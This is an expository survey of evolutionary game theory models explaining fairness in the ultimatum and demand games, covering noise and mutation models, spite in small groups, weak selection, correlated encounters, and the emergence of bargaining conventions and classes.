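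Gale, Binmore and Samuelson also simulated two games in which the subgame-perfect outcome is just as lopsided. In one, several buyers bid for an object and the seller takes the highest bid. In the other, the best-shot game, two players contribute in turn to a shared good, but only the larger contribution counts, so the first player can leave the cost to the second. In both games, laboratory play and the simulations moved quickly towards the subgame-perfect outcome. This is better evidence for the model than a good fit to the ultimatum game alone, since one would expect a general reluctance to accept unequal outcomes to show up in all three games.

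Gale and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about the best-shot game. In their two-choice version, the first player contributes only if the second would otherwise do so no more than about 11 per cent of the time. Uniform errors push the second player's contribution rate towards half, so they can't sustain an outcome in which the second player holds out and the first contributes.

The two groups disagreed about whether to predict end points or early behaviour. Gale and colleagues argued that end points depend only on general features of learning, while behaviour along the way depends on fine details. They therefore wanted experiments long enough to reach an end point. Roth and Erev found the reverse in their simulations, where learning rules with different end points produced similar behaviour in the early rounds. For experiments of ten rounds, Roth and Erev have the better case, and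 the noise model supports them. From uniform starting populations, offers first nearly stopped changing at 7 or 9 under every combination of noise levels, including those under which they later fell to 1.

### Other ways of learning

Gale and colleagues expected their result to hold for any rule under which a strategy's share of the population grows smoothly with its payoff advantage. The result fails if all responders switch at once to the better reply, however small the gain, because a single stray low offer would then make every refuser start accepting.

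The later paper *Using Minigames to Explain Imperfect Outcomes in the Ultimatum Game* extends the two-offer analysis to the full game. For each equilibrium that is not subgame perfect, it identifies a small game within the large one. Two critical variables in each small game behave like x and y in the chain-store version, so one can draw the balance between selection and mutation on a plane and see why some of these equilibria are stable.

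A small change in the learning rule can determine whether refusals last, even when nobody makes errors of the kind that Gale and colleagues assumed. Suppose that players in the chain-store version test both of their actions against random opponents, adopt whichever earned more, and choose at random after a tie. With one trial of each action, low offers slowly take over. With two, the population settles at about 44 per cent high offers, and a quarter of responders refuse low ones. These refusals persist because a responder may happen to meet proposers who make high offers while testing refusal and proposers who make low offers while testing acceptance, so that refusal earns more. With three trials of each action, low offers take over again.

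### Errors that push averages upwards

Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that the 1995 model's result depends too heavily on uniform errors. They object to its mutation bias, the tendency of mutation (another word for noise here) to push the population average in one direction by itself. A strategy drawn uniformly from 1 to 40 averages 20.5, so if the average minimum is 5, a responder who switches at random will raise their minimum by 15.5 on average. Selection lowers minimums, but uniform mutation raises them whenever they are low, and a higher mutation rate strengthens this effect. Part of the result therefore comes from the modeller's choice of range and distribution, which makes the model a poor explanation of why people refuse low offers.

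To reduce the bias, Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt the model with local mutation. They divided the sum into 50 steps and let a mutant move at most two steps up or down, with all changes equally likely. These mutations don't shift the average, except near the ends of the range, where there is no room to move further out. Local mutation needed much higher rates than uniform mutation to produce similar offers and minimums. Their example uses a rate of 0.75 for local mutation and 0.15 for uniform mutation.

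Those rates are hard to compare with the ones in the 1995 table because Akdeniz and van Veelen scaled payoffs to run from 0 to 1, while Gale and colleagues let them run up to 40. The larger payoffs make selection forty times as strong relative to noise. On the newer scale, the highest noise level in the 1995 table would be less than 0.003. At such low rates, uniform errors hardly change the average offer directly, since nearly all proposers still make the same offer.

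The bias matters more among responders. Uniform errors keep producing minimums of 8 and 9, which stop proposers from lowering an offer of 9 by one unit, while local errors produce fewer of them. A responder whose minimum moves from 9 to 10 starts refusing the usual offer and soon disappears, and no responder with a distant minimum switches to replace it. The criticism therefore weakens the case for an offer as high as 9, even at low noise levels.

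Akdeniz and van Veelen also found that low mutation rates allow several stable outcomes. With uniform mutation at a rate of 0.05, the most common offer could settle at 7.5, 8.5 or 9.5 out of 50, depending on the starting population. At 0.075 and above, there was only one outcome. In 1,600 earlier runs by Gale and colleagues, final offers varied more widely with the starting population, from 1 to 10 out of 40. When mutations are rare, the outcome therefore depends heavily on where the population starts, which the model does not explain.

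This criticism does not undermine the original argument that learning need not lead to the lowest offer. Selection acts weakly on refusals that nobody tests, whether errors are uniform or local, and the run without any errors still ended at 9. The model is much less successful at explaining the offers people actually make. With uniform errors it can sustain offers of up to a quarter of the sum, while laboratory proposers offer about 40 per cent. It also implies that lower minimum acceptable offers should always be at least as common as higher ones, because refusing never earns more than accepting, but experiments do not find this.

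## Small populations and chance: two further routes to refusal

In the models so far, refusing an offer could reduce the responder's payoff only slightly, but it never gave the responder an advantage. In a small population it can, because the proposer is one of the responder's few competitors and loses more from a refusal than the responder does whenever the offer is below half. Chance also plays a larger part in small populations, where a strategy with a low payoff can spread by luck.

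### Losing less than the proposer

*The Indirect Evolutionary Approach To Explaining Fair Allocations* (Huck and Oechssler, 1998) bases its model on the first of these effects. Proposers choose between an equal split and a very small offer. Some responders are egoistic: they care only about money and accept every offer. The rest are revengeful, and get enough satisfaction from refusing a small offer to outweigh the money they give up. Only money, not this satisfaction, counts towards reproductive success.

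Suppose that N players divide sums of 10, that everybody offers 1, and that each player meets every other player once in each role. A responder who refuses these offers loses 1 in each of N − 1 games, while each other player loses 9 in the one game where the refuser turns down their offer. The refuser therefore ends up ahead of any egoistic player in the group if N − 1 is less than 9, that is, if N is less than 10. Other refusers don't affect this comparison, because they turn down the offers of both players.

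In a group of five with one refuser, for example, the refuser earns an average of 9 per opponent, all of it as proposer. Each of the others earns 10 from each of three opponents and 1 from the refuser, an average of 7.75. In a group of twenty with one refuser, the refuser still averages 9, but the others average about 9.5.

For a sum of 1 and a low offer l, refusing raises a player's relative standing when

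l(N − 1) < 1 − l, which simplifies to l < 1/N.

Refusing a tenth of the sum pays only in groups of fewer than ten, and refusing 30 per cent pays only in groups of two or three. Rand, Tarnita and colleagues (2013), in *Evolution of fairness in the one-shot anonymous Ultimatum Game*, objected that the effect is negligible in all but the smallest groups. Huck and Oechssler point out that people who have acquired a taste for revenge will act on it even where it doesn't pay, which could explain refusals among strangers in a laboratory. But this doesn't explain how people came to refuse offers as large as 30 per cent, since in a group of ten they would have lost more by refusing than each of their rivals lost.

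### Preferences that evolve and offers that adjust

In Huck and Oechssler's model, selection acts on preferences, and players make the best choices they can given those preferences. Güth and Yaari introduced this method, the indirect evolutionary approach, in 1992. In their model, players could recognise each other's preferences, so a revengeful responder received better offers. Huck and Oechssler's proposers know only how many players of each type are in the group.

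That is enough for them to adjust their offers. An equal split earns the proposer 5 for certain, while an offer of 1 earns 9 if the responder accepts. Proposers therefore offer half once at least four ninths of the other players are revengeful. In a small group, revengeful players become more common until everyone offers half. After that, no offers are refused, and both types earn the same.

The result reverses if selection acts on fixed strategies instead. Huck and Oechssler found that low offers then prevail almost all the time. Drift replaces refusers with lenient players, as in the two-offer game, and low offers spread. Equal splits return only if one mutant refuses low offers and, once refusers have become common, another offers half. When proposers choose their own offers, they switch to offering half without a mutation.

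Fairness in the model thus depends on both small groups and well-informed proposers. Huck and Oechssler acknowledge that assuming players know the make-up of their group is demanding, but they suspect the result would hold if players learned of changes one round late. They intended the model to explain the preferences people bring to an experiment, and therefore how people play in the first round. Learning could still change how they play in later rounds.

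### Spite and local competition

Spite is behaviour that harms both oneself and someone else. Schank and Miller class Huck and Oechssler's model as a model of spite, along with two models from 2014, one by Forber and Smead and one by Barclay and Stoller that emphasises local competition.

Local competition matters because the 1/N limit comes from comparing refusers only with members of their own group. In the group of five, the refuser averaged 9 and the others 7.75. Players in a neighbouring group where everybody accepts low offers average 10. If the two groups compete for the same places in the next generation, the refuser is ahead of four players and behind everyone in the neighbouring group. Competition between groups doesn't favour fairness either, because refusals only reduce a group's total and, as Rand and colleagues note, a group that makes and accepts minimal offers earns as much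 on average as one that splits everything equally.

Huck and Oechssler extended their model to a large population divided into groups, which split when they reach a maximum size. They prove that if this maximum is below 1/l, equal offers prevail almost always in the long run, however large the whole population is. If groups can grow larger, some may settle on equal splits and others on low offers. The proof compares the number of mutations needed to move a group from each state to the other, in the limit where mutations become extremely rare. It does not show how long the change would take. Payoffs are compared across the whole population, so the first refuser in a group still earns less than people in groups without refusals.

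### Copying with errors

Rand and colleagues relied on chance rather than small groups. They simulated 100 players, each with an offer p and a minimum acceptable offer q between 0 and 1. Every player meets every other in both roles. One player, picked at random, then dies or gives up their strategy, and the replacement copies somebody in the population. The probability of copying a particular player is proportional to

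exp(wπ),

where π is that player's average payoff and w is the strength of selection. With probability u, the replacement instead draws a new offer and a new minimum at random from the whole range.

Suppose the sum to be divided is 1 and one player earns 0.1 more than another. When w, the strength of selection, is 0.1, others are 1 per cent more likely to copy the higher earner than the lower one. They are 11 per cent more likely to do so when w is 1, and 2.7 times as likely when w is 10. Selection might be weak because ultimatums are a small part of life, or because people can't easily tell how well others are doing.

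### Why weak selection favours refusals

When mutations are very rare, a new strategy either dies out or takes over before the next one arrives. The population therefore contains at most two strategies at once, and a strategy's success depends on how it does against one rival at a time.

Players who offer more than the minimum they would accept are vulnerable to a rival who offers slightly less but still enough to be accepted. Players who offer less than their own minimum refuse each other's offers. The best candidates are therefore strategies whose offer equals their minimum.

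Suppose one strategy offers x and refuses anything less, while its rival does the same with a smaller number, y. When the two meet, each proposes once. The rival accepts x, leaving the more generous player with 1 − x. The generous player refuses y, so both earn nothing from that offer. Overall, the generous player earns 1 − 2x more than its rival, which is a positive amount whenever x is below a half. Each strategy earns 1 against itself, so the generous one then does better in a population with equal numbers of both. As in Huck and Oechssler's groups, refusing helps by reducing a rival's payoff.

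A generous newcomer still starts at a disadvantage, because almost everyone it meets makes offers that it refuses. As in the two-offer game, its share of the population must exceed x before it earns more than its rival. Strong selection would normally remove it long before then, but under weak selection its share can exceed x by chance.

A higher x beats more rivals but by a smaller margin, since the lead of 1 − 2x shrinks to nothing at an equal split. If rivals are equally likely to use any number from 0 to 1, the average lead is x(1 − 2x) from rivals below x and x(1 − x) from those above. (Rivals above a half give away more than they keep, which is why the second term is positive.) The total is

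2x − 3x²,

which is highest at x = 1/3. Rand and colleagues showed that one third remains the best value when offers and minimums can differ.

### Why frequent mutation favours generous offers

When mutations are frequent, many strategies are present at once, and a strategy's success depends on how much it earns against all of them. If responders' minimums are spread evenly from 0 to 1, an offer of p is accepted with probability p and earns the proposer p(1 − p) on average, which is highest when p is one half. Responders do best with a minimum of zero, because every refusal loses them money and no longer holds back one particular rival. Frequent mutation therefore raises offers and lowers minimums.

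Between these extremes, the outcome depends on Nu, the population size multiplied by the mutation rate. For very weak selection, Rand and colleagues derived the most common strategy exactly. It is one third for both numbers as long as Nu is no more than 1. Above that,

p = (1 + Nu)/(4 + 2Nu) and q = 1/(2 + Nu).

| Nu | Mutation rate for 100 players | Most common offer | Most common minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
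| 1 or less | 0.01 or less | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.46 | 0.08 |

The model therefore produces the typical experimental pattern of generous offers and lower but positive minimums only when selection is weak and there is a fair amount of mutation. The same formulas hold for separate populations of proposers and responders, with 2Nu in place of Nu. Unlike the model of Gale and colleagues, this one doesn't require responders to make more errors than proposers.

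### Matching the laboratory averages

In the simulations, average offers and minimums were both close to 0.5 under very weak selection. As selection became stronger, both fell towards zero, but minimums fell faster. Rand and colleagues then looked for settings that reproduced typical experimental results, which they put at average offers of 0.3 to 0.5 and average minimums of 0.2 to 0.35.

They searched mutation rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and found several combinations that met both targets. A higher mutation rate required stronger selection to balance it, while a larger population required weaker selection. To illustrate how individual strategies varied, they used a mutation rate of 0.01 and a selection strength of about 0.16, at which a payoff lead of 0.1 makes a player only 1.6 per cent more likely to be copied. Offers varied more than is usual in experiments, and some players offered more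 than half, which almost no real subjects do.

### An experiment on uncertainty

Rand and colleagues also tested two predictions on people. If weak selection raises both offers and minimums, people who find it hard to tell who is successful should offer more and set higher minimums. If frequent mutation raises only offers, people who find others inconsistent should offer more without setting higher minimums.

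They recruited 140 subjects through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Each earned $0.20 for taking part and played one anonymous ultimatum game over $0.40. Before learning their role, subjects stated the smallest offer they would accept and the offer they would make. They then rated, on five-point scales, how clear it was which people in their daily lives were more successful, and how accurate first impressions of other people are. The second rating was a proxy for how consistently others behave. The table gives the regression coefficient for each additional point on the scale.

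| Rating | Effect on offer | Effect on minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer who is successful | −1.33 (P = 0.016) | −1.10 (P = 0.029) |
| First impressions more accurate | −1.24 (P = 0.031) | +0.29 (P = 0.568) |

All four results fit the predictions, and they changed little when Rand and colleagues controlled for age, sex, income, education and residence in the United States. But they are weak evidence for the evolutionary model. The study measured each idea with a single question, and trust in first impressions is a loose proxy for a mutation rate. The results on offers also have a simpler explanation, because anyone unsure how a stranger will respond has reason to offer more for safety. That doesn't explain the link between unclear success and higher minimums, the most distinctive of the four findings, but this link rests on one modest correlation among 140 people.

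### The rerun with local mutation

New strategies in these simulations come from the whole range, so the mutation bias discussed in the previous section affects them too. Akdeniz and van Veelen reran the model with local mutation, in which an offer or a minimum moves up or down by at most 0.1. They also let offers and minimums mutate separately, and replaced the whole population at once instead of one player at a time. They checked that these last two changes made little difference.

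With local mutation, average offers and minimums were lower, and it took weaker selection to raise them to laboratory levels. Higher mutation rates were not a full substitute. At a selection strength of 1 or 10, the averages stayed below those levels even when every newcomer mutated. At 0.1 they could reach them, but only with very high mutation rates. (Akdeniz and van Veelen add that such rates need not be taken literally, since sexual reproduction can maintain the same variety with fewer mutations.)

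Under strong selection, a clear gap between offers and minimums appeared with local mutation but not with global mutation. Local mutation keeps most minimums close together, so a slightly higher offer avoids many refusals. The same increase avoids very few when global mutation scatters minimums across the whole range.

The remaining way to reach laboratory averages is to weaken selection further, but Akdeniz and van Veelen argue that matching the averages this way means little. Offers and minimums drift over the whole range without selection, so they average 0.5, the midpoint, whereas very strong selection keeps them near zero. Some strength in between will therefore produce almost any average below 0.5, whatever the reason people refuse low offers.

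Very weak selection also produces populations unlike real ones. Akdeniz and van Veelen illustrate this with a simulation run in which both the selection strength and the mutation rate were 0.001. At most moments, nearly all players had the same offer and the same minimum, but over time both moved across the entire range. The average of 0.5 over the whole run therefore rarely matched the population at a given moment. If different societies correspond to different moments in such a run, people within a society should behave almost identically, and societies should differ enormously. Experiments find much more variation within societies, and much less between them, than this predicts.

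Offers and minimums also moved almost independently in that run. The average offer was below the average minimum nearly half the time, and most offers would then have been refused. In cross-cultural experiments, by contrast, offers are related to what responders in the same society will accept.

A selection strength of 0.001 is far below the 0.16 that Rand and colleagues used in their illustration, so these mismatches appear in an extreme form. The uniformity is harder to avoid, because it depends mainly on the mutation rate. Rand and colleagues calculated that a population of 100 under very weak selection contains on average only 1.5 different strategies at a mutation rate of 0.001, about five at 0.01, and 26 at 0.1. But Akdeniz and van Veelen found that at a mutation rate of 0.1, with global mutation and a selection strength of 0.001, strategies were spread almost evenly over the whole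 range, which doesn't resemble laboratory behaviour either.

Schank and Miller question whether selection would have been weak, since dividing resources matters a great deal for survival. In the range of payoffs they considered, 0 to 0.5, a selection strength of 0.1 makes a player with the highest payoff only about 5 per cent more likely to reproduce than one who earns nothing. Differences in reproduction became roughly comparable to differences in payoff only at a strength of about 5. Rand and colleagues' suggestion that people misjudge each other's success is easier to defend for imitation than for biological reproduction, which doesn't require anyone to judge success.

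### The most common strategy

Rand and colleagues had anticipated the objection that weak selection merely lets averages drift upwards. They argued that if selection always favoured the lowest offers and minimums, the lowest strategy would remain the most common even when drift raised the average. But in their simulations, at a mutation rate of about 0.06, the most common strategy had a positive minimum and a still higher offer unless selection was strong. At a selection strength of 100, the most common strategy had the smallest positive offer and minimum the simulation allowed, one twelfth of the sum.

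This is a good reply to the claim that the averages reflect only the midpoint of the range. Drift alone would not make one strategy more common than the others, and the contests between pairs of strategies explain why the peak lies where it does. But as selection approaches zero, all strategies become almost equally common, so the strategy at one third is the most common by only a tiny margin.

The position of the peak also depends on global mutation, because the figure of one third comes from averaging over rivals drawn evenly from the whole range. When Rand and colleagues ran simulations with local mutation, average minimums again stayed above zero, and average offers were higher still. But positive averages, which the later rerun also found, don't establish that the most common strategy is still fair when mutations are local.

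The peak does not resolve the objection about uniform populations either. Rand and colleagues pooled strategies over 100 million generations, so a population that was nearly uniform at every moment could still produce a broad distribution with a peak at fair offers if it spent slightly more time making them.

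## Simultaneous demands: how an equal split becomes a convention

In the ultimatum game, high offers last only while enough responders would refuse low ones, and selection does little to keep those responders in the population. An equal split is easier to maintain when neither player moves first. In the demand game, both players claim a share at the same time, and they get what they claimed only if the claims add up to no more than the sum being divided.

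### The rules and the equilibria

Skyrms opens his book with this game, which goes back to the mathematician John Nash. Two people must divide a cake, and neither has a better right to it. Each writes down the percentage they want and hands it to a referee. If the claims add up to 100 or less, both players get what they claimed and the referee keeps the rest. If they add up to more, the referee keeps the whole cake. Each claim is a commitment, because neither player can lower it after seeing the other's.

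Any two positive claims that add up to 100 form a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that a player who changes their claim alone does worse. If the claims are 60 and 40, the player claiming 40 would get 30 by claiming 30 and nothing by claiming 50. The demand game therefore has no change that leaves a player's payoff the same, like the one that lets refusals disappear by drift in the ultimatum game.

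A split of 90 and 10 is also a strict equilibrium, so strictness alone doesn't favour equality. An equal split has an advantage when all players come from one population and nobody can tell in advance who will claim more. If everyone claims 60, they all get nothing, and a newcomer who claims 40 does better. If everyone claims 30, a newcomer who claims 70 does better. The same reasoning rules out every shared claim except 50 and 100. A shared claim of 100 is also unstable, because a few newcomers who claim 45 will sometimes meet each other and earn something, so only 50 remains.

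### A population stuck at a third

A population can also settle at a mixture of claims. Skyrms's main version of the game allows three claims. Modest players claim a third, fair players a half and greedy players two thirds. The table shows what the strategy in each row earns.

| Claim | Against modest | Against fair | Against greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest (1/3) | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Fair (1/2) | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
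| Greedy (2/3) | 2/3 | 0 | 0 |

In a population where everyone is fair, each player earns 1/2, while a modest newcomer earns 1/3 and a greedy one earns nothing. Larger groups of newcomers also fail. In *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, Skyrms considers populations in which more than 70 per cent of players are fair. A fair player then earns at least 0.35, a modest player 0.33 and a greedy player at most 0.2. Fair players therefore take over under any rule of learning or reproduction that makes the most successful strategy more common, such as the replicator equation.

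But a population that is half modest and half greedy is also stable. Modest players always get their third. Greedy players get two thirds from half of their encounters and nothing from the rest, so they also average a third. If greedy players became more common, they would meet each other more often and earn less than modest ones. A fair newcomer gets 1/2 from modest players and nothing from greedy ones, an average of 1/4, so fair players can't spread while they are rare. Everyone would be better off in the all-fair population, because the mixed population wastes a third of the cake on average. Two greedy players lose all of it, and two modest players leave a third unclaimed.

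The starting mix of strategies determines which of the two outcomes the population reaches. In one mixture of all three claims, with one half modest, one third greedy and one sixth fair, everybody earns 1/3, but this mixture is unstable, and a small change sends the population towards one outcome or the other. Skyrms found that most starting populations end at the equal split, but that the basin of attraction of the modest-greedy mixture is too large to ignore. If every starting mixture is equally likely, a little over 70 per cent reach the equal split under the replicator equation. Starting with equal numbers of all strategies led to low offers in his ultimatum model, but here it leads to an all-fair population.

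If players can choose from a finer range of claims, a population can get stuck in other mixtures, some of them closer to equality. For example, if two thirds of the players claim 0.4 and the rest claim 0.6, everyone averages 0.4, while a newcomer who claims 0.5 averages only 0.33.

### Meeting one's own kind

Fair players do best with each other, so they gain if people tend to meet others who make the same claim. Skyrms calls this positive correlation. Suppose that a player meets their own kind for certain with probability r, and otherwise meets a random member of the population. Players whose claim has a share x of the population then meet each other with probability

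x + r(1 − x),

and meet players whose claim has a share y with probability (1 − r)y.

Consider a population of modest and greedy players, with a share m of modest ones. Modest players still earn 1/3. Greedy players earn two thirds, but only from modest partners, so their average is (2/3)(1 − r)m. The two averages are equal when

(1 − r)m = 1/2, or m = 1/[2(1 − r)].

Correlation therefore makes greedy players less common, because it brings them together more often.

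A rare fair newcomer meets another fair player with probability r and a modest one with probability (1 − r)m, which is 1/2. The newcomer gets half the cake from both, and so earns

(1/2)r + (1/2)(1/2) = 1/4 + r/2.

This is more than 1/3 whenever r is greater than 1/6. No mixture of all three claims then stays constant, so fair players keep spreading until they make up the whole population.

Skyrms set the correlation at 1/5. The population without fair players is then 62.5 per cent modest, and a fair newcomer earns 0.35. Skyrms showed that any starting population with some fair players ends up entirely fair under any dynamics in which strategies grow when they earn more than average and shrink when they earn less. The correlation doesn't have to last, since an all-fair population is stable without it.

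Correlation below 1/6 still helps fair players. At 0.1, the unstable mixture of all three claims contains about 7 per cent fair players, compared with 17 per cent with no correlation, so fairness can spread from a smaller initial share of them.

### Players who avoid their own kind

Skyrms gave a biological reason to expect individuals to meet others who use the same strategy: offspring tend to stay near their relatives, who share their genes. D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, replied that this fits badly with his view that the explanation also covers culture. They allowed that people who learn their claims from parents and neighbours might meet others with the same claims. But people who think about their own interests have no general reason to copy those around them. For example, someone surrounded by modest people does best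 by claiming two thirds.

Such people might also choose whom to bargain with. Fair players would want to meet each other, greedy players would want to avoid each other, and modest players would have no preference because they always get their third.

D'Arms and colleagues simulated these preferences in a finite population. Their results closely matched Skyrms's both without correlation and with his correlation level of 0.2 for everyone. When only fair players had the 0.2 correlation, the modest-greedy outcome reappeared. This is because, by the formulas above, the modest share stays at one half if greedy players meet each other no more often than by chance. A fair newcomer then earns 1/4 + r/4, so r has to exceed 1/3 instead of 1/6. Half of the newcomer's advantage in Skyrms's model came from greedy players meeting each other more often than by chance, which they would avoid if they could.

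The next simulation let greedy players avoid each other as effectively as fair players sought each other out. This enlarged the basin of attraction of the modest-greedy outcome by about 67 per cent. Reducing both types' payoffs to account for the effort of searching for partners enlarged it by roughly another 13 per cent.

In his reply, Skyrms accepted that the pattern of correlation can decide the outcome. He proved that small changes to his model with r at 1/5 make no qualitative difference, but said a full explanation would need independent reasons to expect that much correlation. He also suspected that the modest-greedy outcome would become unstable again if players were much better at finding and avoiding each other. This is plausible, since fair players who always found each other would earn 1/2 and do better than everyone else.

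Skyrms (2007), in *Evolution and the Social Contract*, adds that greedy players who do well at first by avoiding each other can't keep doing well if they run out of modest partners. In another version, players can send signals that have no fixed meaning at the start and don't directly affect payoffs. Fair players come to recognise each other, and greedy players come to avoid each other. These patterns later disappear, but by then they have greatly enlarged the basin of attraction of the equal split. Here the correlation arises within the model, so the modeller doesn't have to assume it. Correlation can also come from location, as in the spatial model that *Evolutionary Explanations of Distributive Justice* uses to respond to D'Arms and colleagues.

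### Players who toss a coin

Barrett and colleagues pointed out that Skyrms had considered only players who always make the same claim. They added a strategy called Mix, which claims a third or two thirds with equal probability. Two Mix players average 1/3 against each other, the same as players in the modest-greedy population, and a fair newcomer among them averages 1/4.

Modest and greedy newcomers also earn 1/3 against Mix, but they cannot spread by drift because Mix does better against them than they do against themselves. Mix earns 1/2 against a modest player, while two modest players earn 1/3 each. It earns 1/6 against a greedy player, while two greedy players earn nothing. An all-Mix population is therefore stable, which adds another unfair outcome to the game. Barrett and colleagues expected Mix to be more robust in finite populations than a division into modest and greedy players,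 but they could not say whether it was also more robust than fairness.

Enough positive correlation would still favour fair players, because they earn 1/2 with each other while Mix players earn only 1/3 with each other, but Skyrms assumed too little correlation for this. A fair newcomer in an all-Mix population earns r/2 + (1 − r)/4, where r is the correlation, and this exceeds 1/3 only if r is above 1/3. A modest-greedy population becomes easier for fair players to invade as it shifts towards modest players, but an all-Mix population can't shift this way because every member uses the same strategy.

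Barrett and colleagues also suggested that people might claim half because they think the other player is just like them and will do whatever they do. Half is the most that both players can receive if they make the same claim. This explanation involves neither fairness nor evolution of this kind.

In his reply to the 1999 symposium, Skyrms discussed the evolution of the equal split in both infinite and finite populations. The two cases differ because repeated accidents can move a finite population out of an outcome that it would never leave under the replicator equation. Skyrms also defended the choice of game, arguing that it matters at least as much to a theory of the social contract as the Prisoner's Dilemma, the standard model of the conflict between cooperation and self-interest. Whether human ancestors often faced such a game is a separate question.

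### Learning from past bargains

The economist Peyton Young's *An Evolutionary Model of Bargaining* (1993) describes two populations, such as landlords and tenants, whose members meet in pairs, one from each population, to divide a sum. Before making a claim, each player looks at a random sample of recent bargains to see what the other side claimed, then makes the claim that would have earned the most against that sample. Occasionally, a player makes a different claim by mistake or as an experiment.

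Once all recent bargains have followed the same division, players who make no errors will repeat it, and it becomes a convention. Any division can become one. Errors can upset a convention only if a player's sample contains enough of them to make a different claim worthwhile.

Suppose that claims go up in steps of 10 and landlords get 70 out of 100. If some tenants start to claim 40, a landlord who still claims 70 gets nothing when meeting one of them, while a landlord who drops to 60 gives up only 10 each time. Dropping is better once more than one in seven sampled claims is 40. A tenant who sees some landlords claiming 80 has only 30 to lose, and does better by dropping to 20 only if more than a third of the sampled claims are that high.

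| Convention | Aggressive claims needed to move the first side | Aggressive claims needed to move the second side |
|---|---|---|
| 50–50 | 20% | 20% |
| 60–40 | 17% | 25% |
| 70–30 | 14% | 33% |
| 80–20 | 13% | 50% |

The side with the larger share gives way more easily because it has more to lose from a failed bargain. When errors are rare, a small difference in the number needed to upset a convention greatly changes how likely it is to be upset. If each error independently has a probability of 1 in 100, five errors together are ten thousand times less likely than three. In the long run, the population therefore spends nearly all its time at the convention that takes the most errors to upset, which in the table is the equal split.

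Young proved that, with small enough steps, this convention matches a solution that Nash had proposed for bargaining between rational players. If u and v measure how much the two sides value their shares, and a and b are the fractions of past bargains that they sample, the surviving division gives the first side the share x that maximises

u(x)ᵃ v(1 − x)ᵇ.

The division is equal if both sides value shares in the same way and have the same amount of information. If both sides value each additional unit equally but landlords sample twice as many bargains as tenants, landlords end up with two thirds, because it takes twice as many errors to make up a given percentage of a landlord's sample. Being more averse to risk also lowers a side's share. If landlords value each additional unit equally but tenants' satisfaction grows only with the square root of their share, tenants end up with one third,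 even if both sides are equally well informed.

Young's players respond to past play without considering how others will respond to it. Sáez-Martí and Weibull (1999), in *Clever Agents in Young's Evolutionary Bargaining Model*, introduced players who anticipate the other side's best reply and choose the best reply to that. This sometimes gives them an advantage. But if everyone is equally well informed about past play, Nash's solution is still the only long-run outcome as errors become very rare.

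### How long the long run is

Young's result describes where a population eventually spends its time, but it may take a long time to get there. Axtell, Epstein and Young (2000), in *The Emergence of Classes in a Multi-Agent Bargaining Model*, simulated a related model to measure how long this takes. Players can claim 30, 50 or 70 per cent. Each player remembers the claims of their last few opponents, makes the claim that would do best against them, and occasionally chooses at random.

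At first, all players belong to one population and look alike. With 100 players who each remember ten opponents and choose at random one time in five, one run came close to a norm of equal splits within 80 periods. Another run reached a state that Axtell and colleagues call fractious, in which players switch between claiming 30 and claiming 70. A player who remembers no claims of 50 has no reason to make one, because a claim of 70 succeeds against the same opponents and earns more. This state lasted for more than a billion periods, and players averaged about a quarter of the sum, half of what an equal split would have given them.

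The equal norm is still more durable than the fractious one when errors are rare and memories are long, provided the population is much larger than the number of opponents each player remembers. But the expected wait for a fractious population to reach the equal norm grows exponentially with both memory and population size. With only ten players, each choosing at random one time in ten, the wait was more than 100,000 periods when players remembered 13 opponents and about a million when they remembered 18. Since players bargain about once per period, no human society could wait that long. The long-run argument for equality therefore has little bearing on a large society that starts out fractious, unless people interact in small groups that can change their norms separately.

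### Norms between labelled groups

An unequal norm can be more orderly than the fractious state if players can see who belongs to which group. Axtell and colleagues labeled 50 of their 100 players "dark" and the other 50 "light". The labels did not affect players' abilities or the sums they bargained over. But players now remembered their opponents' labels, and based each claim on their experience with the current opponent's group.

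In one run, players learned to split equally both within their own group and with the other. In another, they split equally within their own group, but after 225 periods most dark players claimed 70 from light players, who claimed 30. Light players had learned to expect high claims from dark players, who had learned to expect low claims from them, so each group's behaviour confirmed the other's expectations. A light player who claimed 50 from a dark player would usually have got nothing. Random early encounters determined which group came out ahead.

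This norm wastes none of the cake, whereas the modest-greedy population wastes a third of it because greedy players sometimes meet each other and modest players leave some of the cake unclaimed. Both players can tell from the labels which claim to make, so their claims always fit together. As Skyrms observes, the labels produce both kinds of correlation at once. People who claim half always meet each other, and this positive correlation favours equality within each group. Those who claim more always meet those who claim less, so the labels also sustain inequality between the groups.

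A third run went even worse for the light players. They claimed little from dark players and were in a fractious state among themselves, while dark players split equally with each other. Every player was still making the best claim given their own experience.

Under the same conditions as before, the equal norm, both within and between groups, is still the only one that survives in the very long run. But Axtell and colleagues didn't try to measure how long a society with classes takes to reach it. Even when each group had ten players and each player remembered ten opponents, the change was too rare to study systematically. A comparable society without labels needed only thousands of periods to leave the fractious state.

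### Minorities and power

In these simulations, the two groups were the same size. The philosophers Justin Bruner and Cailin O'Connor later showed that a difference in size can itself put a group at a disadvantage. If a minority makes up a tenth of the population and people meet at random, its members have nine tenths of their encounters with the majority, while members of the majority have only a tenth of theirs with the minority. The minority therefore learns to deal with the majority much faster than the reverse.

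Suppose that 40 per cent of each group claims a third when dealing with the other group, 20 per cent claims half and 40 per cent claims two thirds. Claiming a third earns 0.33 on average, claiming half 0.30 and claiming two thirds 0.27, so both groups should shift towards claiming a third. The minority shifts faster. Once 60 per cent of its members claim a third, 15 per cent half and 25 per cent two thirds, a member of the majority earns 0.40 by claiming two thirds and 0.375 by claiming half. The majority then learns to claim two thirds, which gives the minority even more reason to claim a third.

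Fast learning can help a group if high claims earn the most at the start, because the faster group may be the first to make them, and the slower group then has to adjust. But low claims are often safer when nobody knows what to expect, so small groups risk ending up at a disadvantage even if nobody is prejudiced against them.

Groups can also differ in what their members receive when bargaining fails. In *New Social Contract Theory*'s (2023) version of the demand game, players whose claims are incompatible each receive a low payoff, called the disagreement point. A person with a better disagreement point risks less by claiming a lot. If the disagreement point is zero, claiming two thirds is better than claiming one third only when more than half of the other group claims one third. If it is 0.2, the threshold falls to about 29 per cent.

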